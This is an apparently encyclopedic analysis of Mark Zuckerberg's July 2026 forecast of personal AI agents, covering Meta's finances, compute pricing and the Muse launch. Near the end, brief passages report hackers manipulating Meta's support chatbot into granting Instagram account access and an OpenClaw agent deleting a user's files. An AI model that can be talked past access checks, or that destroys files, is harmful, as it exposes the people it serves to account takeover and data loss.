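# Zuckerberg's July 2026 forecast that billions of people will have a personal AI agent within five years

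## What Zuckerberg said on 29 July 2026

On 29 July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta Platforms, forecast that billions of people would have a personal AI agent, and gave five years as an example of the time frame. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A personal agent is AI software that knows a person's goals and acts for them over time with limited prompting. According to the official transcript, Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said it was "extremely unlikely" that "you don't have billions of people with a personal agent" if "you look out five years from now, for example," or "whatever period of time you want". He said the agent would be one "that understands your goals" and is "just working on your behalf 24/7 to achieve your goals".

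He was speaking on Meta's quarterly earnings call, where executives read prepared remarks about the company's results and then take questions from financial analysts. Anyone can listen online. The call began at 4:30 p.m. New York time, half an hour after the stock market closed, with the customary warning that statements about the future are based on current assumptions and that actual results may differ. Meta (2026) reported that afternoon that quarterly free cash flow, roughly the cash left after running the business and paying for data centers, had fallen 91% from a year earlier. Its shares fell in after-hours trading.

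Zuckerberg made the five-year forecast in reply to Mark Shmulik of Bernstein, a research and brokerage firm, the third of seven analysts to ask a question. In his prepared remarks, Zuckerberg had promised personal agents "soon" and described a product "easy enough for billions of people to adopt and use", but he had not given a number of years. Shmulik said everyone has a story of someone who comes back from Silicon Valley deep in building agents and tells their parents that they are using AI wrong, as a "glorified search tool". He had been reading an opinion article that Zuckerberg had published the day before, and he asked whether consumers would close what he called the "AI utility gap", the distance between what AI can do and what most people do with it. He also asked whether something was about to break through or whether investors should be "a bit more patient".

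Zuckerberg answered that some things had already broken through. He said AI gains new capabilities every year or so, and each round makes new kinds of product possible. Consumer chatbots were one example, and over the past year coding agents, which write software with little supervision, had become "the first real agentic market". He said coding came first because programmers are willing to do the work of making an agent function, and because coding is a digital, "closed loop" activity, which makes it somewhat easier to train a system on. Meta was betting that personal agents for consumers would also become a massive market, and he then gave the forecast in support of that bet.

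He then accepted much of Shmulik's premise. He said today's "proto-agents" take "a bunch of fiddling". Users have to open a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, to set one up. The agent seems magical for a while, and then perhaps it breaks down. A product for billions of people, he said, would have to "just work". His answer to the question about patience was therefore that the breakthrough had happened for programmers but not yet for less technical people.

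### The wording

"Extremely unlikely" makes this a strong forecast, though Zuckerberg gave no probability and began with "I think". The double negative is a habit of his. In January, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he told investors that it was "hard to imagine a world in several years" in which most glasses were not AI glasses. This phrasing lets him present a future without the product as implausible without explaining how the product would become widespread.

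"Billions" means at least two billion people, which is more than half the number who, by Meta's count, use at least one of its apps on an average day (3.6 billion). Zuckerberg spoke of people "with" a personal agent, which could mean people who rely on one every day or people whose messaging app happens to include one. Meta could satisfy the second meaning long before the first, because it can add a feature to WhatsApp overnight.

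The forecast is nontrivial because the agent it describes would do more than an AI assistant. An assistant, such as the company's own Meta AI, is a chatbot that answers a question and then does nothing until the next one. Asked about flights to Lisbon, an assistant can describe them. Given that its owner hoped to visit a sister there in spring, a personal agent might watch fares for several weeks, check them against the calendar, ask once about the price and then book. According to Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg made the same distinction in April, when he said the goal was "not just to deliver Meta AI as an assistant" but to supply agents that understand a person's goals and "work day and night" on them.

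The conditions "24/7" and "understands your goals" set a high bar. Someone who opens a chatbot twice a week for a recipe does not have such an agent. Without those two conditions, the forecast would be about chatbots and far easier to meet. Zuckerberg went on to list what the agent might help with: health, hobbies, personal finances, running the home, relationships and a career.

Zuckerberg's forecast was about agents that work for individual people, so it doesn't include Meta's business agents, which companies use to answer customers and complete sales in messaging apps. He said on the call that more than a million businesses were using them every week.

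The hedge "or whatever period of time you want" is harder to interpret. It can't be meant quite literally, because the forecast would be absurd for a period of six months. Zuckerberg most likely used five years to mean fairly soon, and would not have objected to seven. July 2031 is the only date his words supply, so it is fair to check the forecast against it, but he left himself room to say then that he had never set a deadline.

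Zuckerberg forecast that billions of people would have an agent, but he did not say that Meta would make those agents. He thought it "almost inevitable that someone does" take up the opportunity, and said it played to Meta's strengths because the company builds consumer products that reach billions and is good at scaling them once they work. The forecast would still come true if OpenAI, Google and a dozen smaller firms supplied all the agents, but Meta's shareholders would then have paid for an effort that lost to competitors. He had stated Meta's own goal more plainly in April, when he closed his prepared remarks by looking forward to "delivering personal superintelligence to billions of people".

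Meta had no personal agent on sale on 29 July. Zuckerberg told Shmulik that the company would ship one "at some point soon", but "we haven't done that yet." (Meta released the product, called Muse, in September.) A few minutes earlier, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had sounded less certain about the longer run. She said that further out "it is harder to predict the exact usage scaling curves", so Meta was preparing land, power and buildings for 2028 and beyond but leaving the decision to buy servers for later. Her remark is consistent with Zuckerberg's forecast, since one can be sure that agents will spread and unsure how fast, but it suggests that Meta was not yet buying equipment based on a five-year date.

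Press coverage left out much of this. The Deccan Chronicle's *Billions of People Will Have Personal AI Agents in Next 5 Years* kept the hedge in its quotation, without the word "or", but omitted it from the headline. It also joined two sentences by changing "And" to "in". In the transcript, Zuckerberg finishes the forecast and then starts a new sentence with "And whatever the domain is", which introduces his list of examples. In the newspaper's version, he seems to predict an agent that can achieve a person's goals in any field.

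*Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS, edited the quotation more heavily, removing "I think that", "for example" and the whole hedge without ellipses. It then described the vision as an assistant for every one of Meta's 3.6 billion daily users. It also credited Zuckerberg with presenting Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, as the model to copy, but Li was the one who described Movida, and the company had installed a business agent rather than a personal one.

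The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* turned the double negative into a flat prediction that billions would each have an agent "within five years". The article ends by saying that Zuckerberg "has named a number and a date", but he was less specific than that, saying "billions" and "for example". Most readers saw the flat prediction, which is easier to score than what he said.

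Zuckerberg soon went further than any of them. In *The Future is for Everyone*, a Meta essay of 10 August 2026, he wrote that "everyone will have an exceptionally capable personal agent" working around the clock, but this time he gave no date.

### How Meta earns and spends its money

Most people use Meta's apps for free, and Meta sells advertisers the chance to reach them. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of the $60.8 billion in revenue that Meta reported for the second quarter of 2026, or almost 98%. About $1 billion came from other services in the apps, mainly subscriptions and the fees businesses pay to send messages on WhatsApp. Reality Labs, the division that makes glasses and headsets, brought in $431 million.

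A personal agent would be a different sort of product for such a company, and an expensive one to run. Showing someone an advertisement takes a moment of computing, while an agent that works all day for its owner keeps using compute, the chips and data centers behind AI models. The industry calls running a finished model inference, as distinct from training it. In April, Li told investors that Meta's investments would provide the inference capacity "necessary to deliver personal and business agents to billions of people". Meta also uses the same chips to train new models and choose which posts and advertisements people see.

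Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, such as data centers, servers and network equipment. Meta's capex figure also includes principal payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like buying in installments. When a company pays for a server, its cash falls immediately, but accountants spread the cost over the server's useful life and deduct part of it from profit each year. This yearly deduction is called depreciation. Because it lags behind the payments, a company can report healthy profits while its cash is falling.

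Free cash flow is meant to catch this. Meta starts with operating cash flow, the cash that the business produces before any capital expenditure, and subtracts capex:

free cash flow = operating cash flow − purchases of property and equipment − principal payments on finance leases

If a company's operations bring in $10 billion in a quarter and it spends $9 billion on data centers, its free cash flow is $1 billion, whatever its profit. Accounting rules do not define the measure, and companies may calculate it differently. Meta warns that free cash flow does not represent spare money it can use as it likes. The figure may be low because a company is in trouble or because it has chosen to build a lot at once, and an investor cannot tell which from the figure.

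### From the 2025 letter to the op-ed

On 30 July 2025, almost a year before the forecast, Zuckerberg published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on Meta's website. He wrote that superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, was "now in sight", and that the open question was what people would direct it towards. He argued that everyone should have their own, to help them reach their goals, make things, be a better friend and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". Others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work, he wrote, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output".

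In the letter, Zuckerberg already used the moral framing of his later statements and wrote of delivering technology to billions of people. He wrote little about products and never used the word "agent". He expected people's main computing devices to be glasses that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears. On timing, he said only that the rest of the decade was likely to be decisive.

Zuckerberg began talking about agents on the January 2026 call. According to Meta's prepared remarks, he said the company was "starting to see agents really work" and argued that much of an agent's value lies in the context it can see, such as a person's history, interests, content and relationships. By 29 April Meta had released Muse Spark, the first AI model from its new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Zuckerberg announced that the company was building a personal agent. He said that plenty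 of agents existed, but "there aren't that many that I would want to give to my mother". When an analyst brought up OpenClaw, an agent that users set up on their own computers, Zuckerberg said it gave an exciting glimpse of what should be possible, but that only hundreds of thousands of people, or perhaps a few million, could get it running.

On the same April call, he claimed that "literally every person in the world" would want some version of such an agent. He told investors to watch first for whether Meta could build an agent that just works, then whether it could turn the people on its apps into hundreds of millions of users and later billions, and finally whether it could make the result increasingly profitable. He added that he had no precise plan for how each product would grow from month to month. His 29 July forecast covered billions of people rather than everyone, but it went further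 than the April claim by predicting that people would have an agent, and roughly when, rather than only that they would want one.

On 23 July, six days before the call, Zuckerberg posted a video on Facebook as part of a wider campaign to promote Meta's view of AI (Axios, *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign*, 2026). The voiceover says, "Some people will have you believe AI will make us less connected," and answers that Meta is "betting on people". Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, described montages of concerts, snowboarding and laughing children, and asked marketing scholars about them. Mara Einstein of Queens College in New York objected that the video showed people having a great time but did not address viewers' real question, which is how AI will affect them once Meta builds it into the apps they use. Ana Babic Rosario of the University of Denver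 thought Meta was inviting people to judge its AI by Facebook's early years, when the company promised to connect friends and family, and to forget its more recent reputation. Both criticisms seem fair of a short advertisement, but they apply less well to the call, where Zuckerberg made an argument.

Zuckerberg (2026) made the case at greater length in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, the Wall Street Journal opinion article that Shmulik had been reading. It was published on Tuesday 28 July, the day before the call. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he took superintelligence as given and asked "who will have access to it". He proposed three principles: individual empowerment as the source of prosperity, invention as the main purpose of superintelligence, and a balance of power as the foundation of safety. He conceded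 that the risks were significant. For biological threats, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on how developers release advanced models. For cybersecurity, he thought wide access to powerful systems was the better defense, which he believes the history of open-source software shows.

Zuckerberg also criticised rival laboratories in the article. He found it surprising that the talk of many AI developers was "so filled with doom", and he did not understand why anyone who thought AI would "eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance" would "rush to build that future". Techstrong, a technology news site, quoted the passage in *Mark Zuckerberg warns against AI power concentration* and took its targets to be Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Knapp (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon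 Valley Approach to AI* that Zuckerberg repeated the complaint that week in an interview with the New York Times, calling the other labs' discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom", again without naming a company.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because a developer who believes that powerful AI will arrive whoever builds it can fear the technology and still want to help shape it. Zuckerberg reasoned in much the same way on the call that somebody was almost bound to build personal agents, so it might as well be Meta. The part of the charge about jobs was also somewhat out of date. Osmonbekov noted that Altman and Amodei had both recently retreated from their starkest warnings about employment, with Altman saying he was "delighted" to have been wrong about entry-level work.

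Unlike the disagreement over jobs, the disagreement over danger was real and current. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI CEOs*, discussed the article alongside a petition that circulated on the same Tuesday. In it, about 1,100 people from the AI industry, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to "pace" the development of automated AI. The signatories feared that capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, whereas Zuckerberg feared that "a handful of institutions" would hold superintelligence and so control economics, science and politics, even if they meant well.

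His remedy was wide distribution, partly through open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Meta was not fully following this approach at the time. When a Barclays analyst asked about it on the call, Zuckerberg said that Meta Superintelligence Labs had needed to work "uninhibited" on the most intelligent models it could build, because an open release takes extra effort to make a model well-rounded. He said he expected the company to "get back to releasing some open source models at some point soon".

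## Meta's case: why agents would reach billions and earn money

On the July call, Zuckerberg argued that personal agents would reach billions of people and that they would earn money, as Meta's shareholders need them to. His arguments were spread across his prepared remarks and his replies to seven analysts.

### Why agents would reach billions

Zuckerberg told Shmulik that coding agents came first because programmers put up with the setup and code is easy to train on. A developer can run an agent's code and see at once whether it passes its tests, and so can score millions of attempts without a human judge. He told Meta's investors that the underlying technology is general, so a lab that has built it can apply it to many uses.

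His two reasons have different implications for consumers. Good design can remove the setup work, but it can't supply a test for whether a diet suits someone or whether a message to an estranged brother struck the right tone. Some household tasks are easy to check, such as whether a booking went through, and agents will probably become reliable at those first. The success of coding agents is therefore decent evidence that an agent could book and buy things, but weaker evidence that one could improve a person's relationships.

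Zuckerberg next argued that Meta knows how to reach a mass audience. He called it "probably the best company in the world" at scaling an experience to billions of people once it has "a product in a format that works". Facebook and Instagram do each have at least 2 billion daily users, and Threads, Meta's rival to X, has passed 500 million monthly users. But Meta did not yet have an agent in a format that works, and a large audience would not fix an unreliable one.

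WhatsApp gives Meta an obvious place to put an agent. Zuckerberg said it was already "the leading surface where people engage with Meta AI", and he expected messaging apps to matter more as people deal with several agents. People who already message family and businesses on WhatsApp would need no new habit to message an agent there. Zuckerberg also said daily users of Meta AI had risen 60% since the company rebuilt it around its Muse Spark model, but he gave no starting number. Because Meta AI is an assistant rather than an agent, the increase shows interest in better chatbots more than demand for agents.

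The last premise was a feedback loop in which more people use an agent, its maker sees where it fails and improves it, and the improvements attract more people. Zuckerberg thought the industry was understandably "obsessed with intelligence" and paid too little attention to this loop, or to the "very clear mental model" of a person's life that an agent would need. The argument favors whichever company gets users first, which may not be Meta. It also conflicts with his promise of privacy, because Meta will learn less from conversations it can't read. Meta had just launched an incognito mode in which even the company can't see what people ask its assistant, and he wanted strong privacy to be fundamental to agents too.

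### Advertising, personal agents and sales to companies

Zuckerberg expected Meta's AI investments to pay off in three lines of business: advertising in the existing apps, personal agents, and sales to companies. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked which of the new products would grow first and give investors a measurable return in 2026 and 2027. Zuckerberg said he was "quite optimistic" about meaningful growth in all of them and did not pick one.

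Advertising has by far the best evidence. Meta's older systems scored each candidate ad separately. Its new Generative Recommender uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to consider the content of ads and a person's preferences together and predict the best match. Li said better models of users' interests, combined with Meta's ad-ranking model, had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 8.3% and conversions (actions the advertiser wanted, such as purchases) by 15.7%.

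Those are Meta's own figures, and Li described no control group, starting level or period for them. Meta could easily have run an experiment that left some users on the old system, and it may have done so. Its sales are consistent with her account. The average price of an ad rose 12% in a year, while the number of ads shown rose 14%. Li attributed the price rise partly to better ad performance, and also to a stronger economy and currency movements. A pilot on Instagram produced a much smaller gain of 1% in conversions within apps. All of this is evidence that AI improves advertising, but none of it depends on anyone using a personal agent.

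Personal agents had no customers in July, so the evidence for the third line must come from business agents. More than a million businesses were using these each week, which is a fast start given that Meta made them available worldwide on WhatsApp and Messenger only during the second quarter. Zuckerberg said on the same call that hundreds of millions of small businesses use Meta's platforms, so at most about one in 200 had adopted an agent. The agents were also free at launch, according to Techstrong's *Meta challenges OpenAI with global launch of AI business agents*, so their early adoption is weak evidence of what businesses would pay.

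Li's main example was Movida, a Brazilian car rental company. Its agent handles a whole booking in one WhatsApp conversation, from choosing the car to payment, and a returning customer can finish in as few as three messages. Over one month, Movida reported 44% more daily bookings through WhatsApp than in the same period a year earlier, and the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. The 85% is impressive if customers were content with the result. The 44% is harder to interpret because Movida had no control group and counted only WhatsApp bookings. Some of those customers might otherwise have booked on its website or by phone, and the company may have been growing anyway. Meta also chose the example, so Movida's results may be better than is typical.

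On a second call that evening, Shweta Khajuria of Wolfe Research asked how much long-term revenue business agents could bring in. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li gave no figure but called them "an extremely adjacent opportunity" to advertising, since Meta already deals with the businesses that would buy them. This is probably the soundest commercial argument in the plan. A florist who already pays Meta to bring in customers has good reason to pay a little more for software that answers them when the shop is closed.

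The same software can also fail in new ways. Reuters reported in June that hackers had got Meta's own AI support chatbot to give them access to prominent Instagram accounts (Paul (2026), in *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent*). Naomi Gleit, the Meta executive in charge of the business products, blamed a faulty check in a separate system, which people discovered by using the agent. Her explanation will not reassure businesses that are about to connect an agent to their own old systems, which may have similar flaws.

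### What Meta would charge

Zuckerberg described "a mix of subscriptions, volume-based pricing" and payment for results. Consumers can already subscribe to Meta One, a package of extra tools and AI features. Techstrong reported that smaller businesses would pay for their agents through subscription tiers, while large ones would pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Over time, Zuckerberg wanted more products to work like Meta's advertising, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". He said this would let Meta run "an efficient auction over our compute".

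He did not explain the rules, but an invented example shows how such an auction could work. Suppose Meta has three spare hours of computing this evening and five customers who each want one. Each customer bids what an hour is worth to them, and the three highest bidders each get an hour and pay the highest losing bid.

| Customer and task | Value of one hour | With three hours for sale | If a company offers $5 an hour for the raw compute |
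|---|---|---|---|
| Florist, whose agent chases unfinished orders | $9 | Wins, pays $3 | Wins, pays $5 |
| Student, building an app | $6 | Wins, pays $3 | Wins, pays $5 |
| Novelist, researching a period | $4 | Wins, pays $3 | Loses |
| Cyclist, planning a tour | $3 | Loses | Loses |
| Film fan, making a video | $1 | Loses | Loses |
| **Meta's revenue** | | **$9** | **$15, including $5 from the company** |

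The compute goes to the tasks people value most. Because the price depends on somebody else's bid, nobody gains by bidding less than an hour of compute is worth to them. If Meta had five spare hours at four in the morning, the price would drop to the minimum it had set, and on a busy evening it would rise. Advertisers are used to prices that change like this, but households may not like them.

If the florist pays only for results, Meta also has to estimate the chance of success. The florist might offer $30 for each order that the agent rescues. If Meta estimates that an hour of work has a 30% chance of rescuing one, the offer counts as a bid of $9 for that hour. At a price of $3 an hour, the florist would owe $10 for each rescued order and nothing when the agent fails. Meta takes over the risk, so if the true chance is only 10%, it will collect an average of $1 for the hour instead of $3.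 Meta has spent years learning to predict whether a person will click or buy, so it is better placed than most companies to sell on these terms.

### Selling intelligence and selling compute

The last column of the table shows a choice that Meta actually faces. Zuckerberg said other companies were offering to take its compute at "a significant premium over what we paid for it". On the later call, Li said Zuckerberg had talked about offers at "multiples of what we paid for it". Neither executive gave a number, and a 30% premium would justify a very different decision from a price three times the cost.

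Zuckerberg did not want to rent out all of Meta's compute, because he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence rather than selling compute directly". By intelligence he meant the work a model does on the chips, whether Meta sells it as an agent, as a coding tool or through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model. He did not explain why the margin should be higher, but the reasons are fairly clear. An hour on a chip is much the same whoever owns the chip, so customers can shop around. A good model is harder to replace, and customers compare its price with the value of the finished work. The seller of intelligence also keeps the savings when it learns to do the same job with half the compute, whereas if it rented out chips by the hour, the customer would get those savings.

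Selling intelligence can earn Meta more than renting out chips, but Meta first has to pay to train a model. Suppose an hour on a chip costs Meta $2 to provide, and that it can rent the hour out for $4 or use it to sell $10 of intelligence. Selling intelligence earns $6 more. If the model cost $10 billion to train, Meta would have to sell about 1.7 billion chip-hours of intelligence, equivalent to keeping some 190,000 chips busy around the clock for a year, before it earned more than it would from renting. These figures are also invented, but with any real ones the higher margin would still pay off only at great volume, and a lab that wants to stay competitive has to keep training new models.

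Ben Thompson, who writes the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, proposed a rule for allocating compute in *A Script for Mark Zuckerberg*, an imaginary speech for Zuckerberg to give on the July call. Meta would rent out part of its compute on short terms and take it back only when it could make more money by using the compute itself. The rental price would then be the minimum return for every internal project. Li described the opposite priority, with Meta's own training and inference first and outside sales second. Thompson's rule seems to protect shareholders better, because it would force Meta to make a comparison it can otherwise avoid. But it would also deny compute to a product that needs several years of losses before it takes off, and Meta expects personal agents to be one.

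Selling intelligence is a better business than selling compute only if the seller does not have to pay another company for the model. Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo asked why Meta did not use the open models that other companies give away. Zuckerberg answered that they were weaker than the best closed models, and that Meta could not be sure other companies would keep releasing them or that governments would let it rely on them. He also argued that models differ in their skills "kind of like people", and that other labs were not tuning theirs for personal agents or small businesses. Meta designs its own data centers, chips and software, so it could fit a model to the job and serve most requests from small, cheap versions.

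Meta has a strong case for owning some AI models, and its accounts support it, since Li listed payments for other companies' AI among the reasons that expenses had grown. Its case for owning one of the world's best models is weaker, because Li said Meta's distribution should let it serve valuable AI products "regardless of whether our models are on the frontier", although she thought a frontier model would open up new markets.

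### Meta Enterprise Platform

Two months later, on 28 September, Meta announced that it was turning the third line of business into a division, Meta Enterprise Platform, and had hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai, the chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to run it (Meta, 2026). The division will sell Muse and Meta's other AI tools to businesses. According to *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (Dina, 2026), Zuckerberg called it the company's "next major pillar", and MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27%. The size of that fall reflects Desai's value to MongoDB more than Meta's chances of success.

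Zuckerberg gave the financial reasoning on the October earnings call, which Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026) abridged and translated into Chinese. He said that training is a large fixed cost, so a company with a leading model should take on as much high-margin inference work as it can. Paying companies would help cover the cost of training the model for consumers who use it for free.

Meta's record in this market is poor. Digital Today, a South Korean technology publication, noted that Meta had tried for more than ten years to sell to companies, with limited results, and had closed Workplace, its collaboration tool for offices. Before creating the new division, Meta had formed a team under Gleit to send engineers to work inside large clients. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* described that as a service model the company "hasn't yet tested". Zuckerberg conceded in July that selling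 to large companies beyond their marketing departments was "a somewhat different muscle". Hiring an experienced outsider is sensible, but Meta's skill at reaching billions of consumers will not help Desai much in selling to a bank.

Thompson had advised against the whole idea. He thought that investing in AI without selling it to businesses was one of Meta's biggest advantages, because the company could concentrate on what people do outside work.

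### The August essay

Zuckerberg explained the philosophy behind the plan on 10 August in *The Future is for Everyone*, which builds on the balance of power, one of the principles in his Wall Street Journal article. He wrote that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity, business and AI itself. He argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everybody, because people's values conflict, but that many agents serving different people would keep one another in check.

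The argument fits a courtroom unusually well because there is a judge and both sides have to appear. In other contests, one attacker can do harm before many well-equipped defenders can prevent it. Zuckerberg partly conceded this about biological weapons, for which he recommended "additional humility" and tighter control of physical materials.

Zuckerberg promised free versions of the agents "accessible to billions of people", with a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want more compute. He claimed that demand would not run out, because even though a person can ask only so many questions in a day, superintelligence could invent an unlimited number of useful things for that person. He also gave a reason to build data centers that is unrelated to sales. He wrote that any lab that does not put substantial compute into letting AI improve itself will fall behind, so Meta and others need enough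 capacity to do that and still devote most of it to people's own goals.

He then connected adoption to safety. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, and Zuckerberg wanted an agent to pursue its user's goals rather than those of the company that built it. People will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, he reasoned, so if billions are using and scrutinising agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This doesn't follow, because people may heavily use a product that doesn't serve them well. Meta has reason to know this, having reached an $18 billion settlement in the same month with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

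The essay's domestic examples drew a different objection. Zuckerberg described an agent that monitors his sleep, watches him exercise, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, asked why a loving father would need or want an AI for any of this (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*). Most parents, she said, are looking for more time with their children. Her point usefully corrects the claim of unlimited demand, because much of what people care about is not work they want to delegate. An agent would still have plenty to do, such as comparing insurance policies, which few people enjoy.

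Zuckerberg's letter does not discuss how Meta makes its money. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500 word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram".

### From wide use to profit

The omission matters because Meta's case is weakest on how popular agents would become profitable. Meta has made popular apps profitable before, by giving them away and later selling advertising in them. But a personal agent costs Meta more for each extra user than those apps, which cost very little.

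Meta's apps brought in $60.4 billion in the second quarter from about 3.6 billion daily users, an annual rate of roughly $67 each. If a personal agent brought in another $67 per user a year, Meta would have about 18 cents per user per day to cover the agent's compute, its other costs and any profit. Zuckerberg said in October that Muse was expensive to run and that he expected to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year, Eastmoney reported. A tenfold gain would cut the cost of a $1-a-day agent to 10 cents, which fits that budget, but a $5-a-day agent would still cost 50 cents.

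He expected revenue to be much higher than that, at least in rich countries. Meta's apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user, and he forecast that Muse would eventually earn more per user, as *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) also reported. Most people would use Muse for free, merchants would pay a commission on purchases, and heavy users and businesses would buy subscriptions. In Eastmoney's translation, he added that the per-user figure refers to what Muse users bring in across all of Meta's apps. If so, he may have been predicting the total value of those customers, including advertising, which is a much easier target.

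Commissions alone would be unlikely to earn Meta $300 a year per user. Zuckerberg says that a little over a quarter of Muse users shop with it and that the average order is above $200. If Meta took a 5% commission, which is a guess, it would earn $10 on a $200 order. It would then need 30 such orders a year for every user, or close to 120, worth about $24,000, for each user who shops. Few households spend that much that way, so subscriptions and advertising would have to supply most of the money.

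Agents could also hurt Meta's advertising business. A person who sends an agent to find a pair of boots browses less and sees fewer ads, and the agent cannot feel a sudden desire for a different pair. If Meta let advertisers pay to influence the agent's choice, the agent would no longer work purely for its owner. Zuckerberg has promised an option to keep the agent's data private, which would prevent Meta from using that data to target ads. However, he said users may choose to connect Muse to Meta's apps for that purpose.

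The danger is smaller for Meta than for a company that sells advertising next to search results. Thompson pointed out that while people are being entertained, Meta mostly shows them products they didn't know existed, and an agent does not replace entertainment. It might free up time for more entertainment. There is no sign of harm so far. In the third quarter, the number of ads Meta showed rose 10% and their average price rose 14%. But any effect would have been too small to see, because only about 10 million people had set up Muse by late October, compared with the 3.64 billion who use Meta's apps daily.

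Meta's best reply is that it may not be able to leave its business as it is. Thompson thought AI threatened every digital company and that failing to invest would cost Meta more in the end. If people are going to shop and plan through agents, Meta is better off owning the agent they use than losing their attention to another company's. That is a good reason to build an agent even if it earns less than the advertising it displaces. But it is a defensive reason, and investors who accept it should expect Meta to spend heavily to protect its existing profits. Zuckerberg hoped for more than that, telling investors in October that Muse could be highly profitable within several years if its efficiency kept improving quickly, and that cash from the existing business would pay for its expansion until then.

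## Muse, the personal agent Meta released in September 2026

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, just under six weeks after Zuckerberg's forecast. At first it was available only to people aged 18 and over in the United States, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). They could use it in its own iPhone and Android app, on the web, or in WhatsApp. Meta planned to add it to its AI glasses.

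Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as "free for most of what people need". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expected the vast majority of people to stay on the free tier, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse carries no advertising. Heavy users can pay $20 or $100 a month for plans that Forkast lists as Power and Maximum. The $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week and the $100 plan 3 billion, according to Radochia's *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (2026). A subscriber who used the $20 plan's full allowance would pay just under one cent per million tokens, so Meta is presumably relying on most subscribers to use far less.

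The agent ran on the Muse Spark model at launch. Meta had released version 1.3 of the model six days earlier, and Wang said its improvements would help with the personal agents Zuckerberg had discussed on earnings calls (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026)).

Meta advertised Muse as the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone", a claim that depends heavily on those last three words. The software developer Manton Reece pointed out that OpenAI had shipped all the pieces a few months before, including a cloud computer of the same size for each user (Reece (2026), in *Muse’s mission*). But OpenAI had labelled them "Work", which gave people little reason to try them on household tasks. In Reece's view, Meta's advance was to combine a playful brand, a real computer and a good enough model. Zuckerberg had said in July that roughly this combination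 was missing.

### One task from start to finish

Meta gives a dinner party as an example of what Muse can help with. If Muse also used the other functions Meta describes, the task might go like this.

A user messages Muse on WhatsApp that she wants to have six friends over on Saturday. She has already connected her Instagram account, calendar and email, and chosen whether Muse can only read her email or also send messages. Muse can turn a recipe video she saved on Instagram into a grocery list and suggest a menu. It can also account for a friend's nut allergy that she mentioned once, weeks ago. According to Meta, Muse can make suggestions like these without being asked.

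Muse then opens a browser on its own computer in Meta's cloud and fills a basket on a grocer's website. The user can watch it work or close the app. If she closes it, Muse carries on and comes back to her when something changes or when it needs her approval. It has to ask before it sends the invitations and again before it pays. If she agrees to the purchase, Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number, so her real card details stay hidden. It also covers eligible purchases against damage, loss and price drops.

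Afterwards, she can read a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Muse will remember the allergy unless she tells it to forget. It keeps long-term preferences in a "Memory" document, which users can edit but cannot switch off completely, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), which summarizes a Wired review.

Muse takes lower-risk actions without asking again if the user has already authorized them. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so by reflex, which would make the approvals worthless. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the user's early choices about access more important than later approval requests.

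Other companies can also stop Muse from completing a task. Amazon blocked it from shopping on its site almost immediately (Bode, 2026, *Meta's Latest AI Product Is A Terrifying And Hilarious Mess*). Resy, a restaurant booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Meta can't fix this by improving Muse, because a shop that sells advertising or wants to recommend its own products has good reason to keep agents out.

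### Safeguards that software enforces

Meta's employees had used Muse since early 2026. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that this was the first time they had given software their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Another Meta employee, Summer Yue, had publicly described how an OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac.

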